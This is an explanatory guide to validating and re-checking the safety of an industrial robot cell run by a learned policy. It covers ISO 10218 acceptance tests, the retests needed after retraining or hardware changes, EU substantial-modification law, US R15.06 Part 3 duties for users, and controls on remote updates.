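Part 2 requires verification that the cell meets its specification, for example that the arm stops within 0.35 m, and validation that the specification suits the cell's actual use. A cell with a 0.35 m margin at the fence could pass verification but fail validation, because a part can fly 0.49 m if the gripper opens while the arm is moving at full speed.

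The ISO 10218 table of contents has separate headings for checking guards and protective devices, safety function settings, and the limits for contact with people. Force measurements are needed only where the arm may touch someone while moving, so the example cell does not need them as long as it relies on speed and separation monitoring (SSM).

Annex H is a 35-page table that matches the design requirements to ways of checking them. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the equivalent table in the 2011 edition was binding, while this one is informative. An integrator may choose a different method but may not skip the check, because the main text still requires it.

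### What the handbook must record

The handbook clause has grown from 10 subsections to 23. For each safety function, the handbook must state what the function does, its PL or SIL, its inputs and outputs, its response time and its settings. Annex D contains a template. The table shows possible entries for the example cell, where the output is always a stop signal to the arm's drives.

| Safety function | Level | Input | Response time | Setting |
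|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop at the bin | PL d | Light curtain | 150 ms | Manual reset, then a separate start |
| Separation monitoring | PL d | Scanner | 150 ms | 2.08 m |
| Workspace limit | PL d | Joint sensors | 24 ms | Zone of 2.0 m by 1.5 m |
| Monitored speed | PL d | Joint sensors | 24 ms | 1.0 m/s |
| Emergency stop | PL c | Buttons | 150 ms | Stop category 1 |

The handbook must also give the stopping distances for SSM, and the effective masses, contact areas and force limits for PFL. A technician who measures a stop three years later needs these figures for comparison.

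None of the handbook headings is specific to a learned policy, so the integrator should add the policy's version, the condition sheet, the test results and the jam rate assumed in the risk assessment.

### An acceptance check for the example cell

A taught test program, rather than the policy, should move the arm in the first eight steps, because the policy may never produce the worst case during a test. Engineers turn off any clipping or safety filter, keep everyone out of the arm's reach and begin each motion test at low speed.

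| Step | What the integrator does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dimensions | Measures the gripper, the longest part and the arm's mounting | They match the safety settings |
| 2. Stopping distance | Interrupts the light curtain while the arm carries 6 kg at 1.0 m/s and full permitted reach | The worst of 30 stops takes at most 0.35 m and 0.55 s |
| 3. Boundaries | Drives the arm across each side of the zone while it accelerates, once with the gripper first and once with the elbow | The arm stops within 0.25 m of the limit |
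| 4. Speed limits | Commands 1.2 m/s in automatic mode and 300 mm/s in manual mode | The arm stops or stays below the limit |
| 5. Safeguards | Trips the gate, light curtain, scanner, enabling device and every emergency stop, one at a time | The arm stops and does not restart by itself after a reset |
| 6. Separation | Moves a test object towards the fixture from each side | The stop begins before the object is within 2.08 m of the arm |
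| 7. Standstill | Sends a motion command during monitored standstill | The arm moves less than the gap that protects the operator's fingers |
| 8. Power loss | Cuts the electricity and compressed air while the arm holds a part | The arm does not sag, and the gripper keeps the part |
| 9. Checksum | Locks the settings and records the checksum | The robot and the handbook show the same code |
| 10. Policy | Runs the test plan, then stops and restarts the policy in the middle of picks | Failures and jams stay within the assumed rates, and no old command moves the arm |
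| 11. Final comparison | Reads the checksum again | Nobody has changed a limit during the policy tests |

During the boundary test, an accelerating arm may hit the fence and damage the cell if the monitoring reacts more slowly than expected. The integrator can move the zone boundary 0.5 m inwards for the first attempts. This temporary change alters the checksum, so the checksum comes later in the list.

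In the safeguard test, the log has to record which device caused each stop. Otherwise a working scanner could stop the arm before the tester opens the gate, and a broken gate switch would pass.

### Which results outlast the policy

The first nine steps do not involve the policy, so their results stay valid when someone replaces it, but only if the settings cover everything the new policy can do. Suppose the integrator modelled a 30 cm bar as extending 15 cm beyond the gripper, because the old policy always held bars in the middle. If the new policy grips a bar by the end, the bar extends 15 cm further than the safety controller assumes. If the arm then stops 0.25 m past the limit, the end of the bar reaches 0.40 m past it, which is 5 cm beyond the fence line.

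A cell that uses power and force limiting (PFL) also needs a new review of its contact situations after retraining, because each contact measurement covers only the edge and posture tested.

Test results for the policy itself do not carry over to a new version, even if the new version is better on average. The runtime monitor's thresholds also stop being valid. A classifier that uses the policy's activations is especially likely to become unreliable, because retraining changes those activations.

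Repeating the whole test plan takes 8,200 picks, or about 14 hours: 3,000 baseline picks, 1,500 with held-out parts, 2,700 for nine single changes and 1,000 for ten combinations. Monthly retraining would use less than 3 per cent of the cell's 6,000 operating hours a year, but weekly retraining would use about 12 per cent, so it makes sense to collect improvements into fewer releases. A policy that kept learning during production could not be tested this way, because it would never have a fixed version.

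Some safety results become outdated even if nobody deliberately changes anything. If worn brakes reduce the deceleration from 2.5 to 2.0 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 0.35 to 0.40 m. The user therefore has to measure the stopping distance at regular intervals, whether or not the policy is retrained.

### Changes and the checks to repeat

The table lists the minimum for common changes. Each one also calls for a look at the risk assessment and a comparison of checksums.

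| Change | Safety checks to repeat | Policy checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy, same task | Review of grips, falling parts and contact situations | Full test plan, restart test and monitor calibration |
| New part, same size and weight | Review of edges and grip on power loss | Tests with the new part, alone and mixed with others |
| Heavier or longer part | Dimensions, payload, stopping distance, boundaries and separation | Full test plan and monitor calibration |
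| New gripper | All motion and power-loss tests, and any contact measurements | Full test plan, probably after new demonstrations |
| Moved or replaced policy camera | None, unless a safety function also uses the camera | Camera alignment, baseline, lighting tests and monitor calibration |
| Moved or replaced scanner | Safeguard test, response time and separation | None, unless the scanner blocks a camera or changes how often the arm stops |
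| New speed or workspace limit | Stopping distance, boundaries, speed and separation | Baseline, cycle time and number of stops |
| Update to the safety controller's software | Every safety function | Restart test |
| Arm moved to another place | Dimensions, boundaries, safeguards and separation | Camera alignment and full test plan |

One change can affect several checks. Suppose a stronger gripper can lift three parts instead of two, so the moving mass rises from 20 to 23 kg. With the same braking torque, the stopping distance grows to 0.38 m and the required separation grows from 2.08 to about 2.21 m.

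### Who approves a change

ISO's introduction to Part 2 lists robot makers, integrators, users and service providers among those with a stake in a cell's safety, but does not separately list a company that supplies the policy. The contracts therefore have to define that company's duties.

The robot maker is responsible for the arm's built-in safety functions and their published data. The integrator sets the limits, carries out the acceptance check and writes the condition sheet. The user, the company running the cell, controls access, keeps the records and decides whether production may continue after a change. The model supplier should disclose what data it used and what changed in each version, but should not decide alone when a version is deployed. A factory that retrains its own policy takes on the supplier's duties and must also arrange the tests.

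Robot makers' manuals may not fully divide responsibilities between supplier and user. Hyundai Robotics' *1.5 Validity and responsibilities* assigns risk assessment, setup checks, training, and control over safety devices to "suppliers and users" together, so the contract should name one party for each task.

It should also specify sample parts. The Robotic Industries Association's *Technical Report for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2019) lists material samples and their variation as part of the agreement between user and integrator. For a learned policy, those samples largely determine the training conditions. If the user sends only clean parts, the oily ones will fall outside those conditions from the first day.

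### Substantial modification in EU law

From 20 January 2027, some changes will create a new legal manufacturer. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change to a machine after it enters the market or service. The change counts only if all of these conditions apply:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
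- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

According to Fabrico's maintenance guide, *EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, Article 18 treats whoever makes such a modification as the manufacturer. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that this party must then repeat the CE marking process, in which the manufacturer declares that the machine meets EU requirements.

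Ordinary retraining of the example policy should not meet this definition. The risk assessment already covers any motion within the limits, so a new path creates no hazard that needs another safeguard. The integrator can also plan for retraining by describing the permitted parts, the kinds of update and the tests that each version must pass.

If the factory had no such plan and taught the policy to remove sharp edges with a spindle, this would probably be a substantial modification, because the spindle needs an interlock and the interlock changes the safety control system. If a new policy only carried parts higher and the factory added a fixed mesh panel to catch dropped parts, the modification would probably not be substantial, because the panel doesn't change the safety control system. The factory would still have to reassess the risk.

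Elomatic, an engineering consultancy, writes that a software update can trigger a new assessment if it alters a machine's safety profile. This is a useful warning, but the legal definition of a substantial modification is narrower. Official guidance may settle borderline cases. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that a working group was dealing with substantial modification, but the four chapters published by then did not cover it. Until official guidance does, FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a Dutch industry guide, can help companies document how they decided whether a change was substantial.

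### What US practice asks of users

ISO 10218 is written mainly for robot makers and integrators, so the United States added a third part for users to its national version, R15.06. Part 3 came out on 29 October 2025 (The Robot Report, *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots*, 2026). According to Robotics & Automation News, it covers operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices, because risks often arise when a user reconfigures or maintains a cell. Its predecessor, a 2019 technical report from the Robotic Industries Association, also covered modifications and change management but could not set requirements.

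The standard is voluntary, but Mehta (2025) reports in *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification* that it falls under OSHA's General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards. A user who ignores the standard may therefore find it hard to argue that a hazard was unknown.

Maren Roush, the trade association A3's standards manager for robotics, told Mehta that the standard also suits AI-driven robots because it requires risk assessment. This holds for the hazards around the arm, but the user still needs to test the policy's performance separately. Roush (2026), in *What Should Quality Professionals Know About the Updated U.S. Robot Safety Standard?*, recommends keeping records of risk assessments, validation, configuration, changes and inspections, since software updates can alter a system over time. In the example cell,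 each configuration record should link a policy version to the corresponding checksum and test results.

### Remote updates

A model supplier can replace a policy over the network without anyone visiting the cell. Part 2 requires the integrator to assess cyber threats and protect the controls against unauthorized access. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 2 also sets conditions for activating remote control and rules for the priority of local control. The handbook has to describe protections such as firewalls and recovery plans, and the updates that the user must install.

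A malicious policy could throw parts or ram the fixture while staying within the safety limits. An authentic update from the supplier can do the same by mistake, so a valid digital signature does not replace the tests.

For the example cell, the supplier should deliver each update to a storage area that the policy cannot run from. The user checks the signature and version, stops the cell normally and confirms that nobody is in it. A named person then activates the update on site for testing, and production resumes only after the update passes. The old version stays available, but returning to it is safe only if the gripper, cameras and parts still match those in its records.

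The Machinery Regulation adds a requirement to protect against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate changes to software and data. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed a guidance chapter about this requirement on 5 November 2026. The guidance is not legally binding.

### Signs that the checks have lapsed

Protective stops can reveal a change that nobody recorded. If one pick in 100,000 crosses a limit, the example cell has about three such stops a month. At that rate, ten or more in a month would happen by chance only about once in 900 months. If the checksum is unchanged, the user should first check the policy version, parts and cameras. More runtime monitor alarms or more jams also suggest that something has changed.

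A changed checksum may mean that someone has raised the speed limit to recover lost output. With the limit at 1.2 m/s, the required separation grows from 2.08 m to 2.33 m, but the scanner still triggers the stop at 2.08 m. Raising the monitor's threshold to silence its alarms is less dangerous than raising the speed limit, but it hides failing picks.

People may also bypass a safeguard without touching any setting, for example by taping over a gate switch. Annex J of Part 2 gives guidance on preventing this at manual loading stations such as the fixture. The user should find out why people want to bypass it, since a policy that jams 24 times a shift gives them a strong reason. After restoring the safeguard or limit, the user has to inspect the fence and fixture for damage and repeat the affected checks before production resumes.
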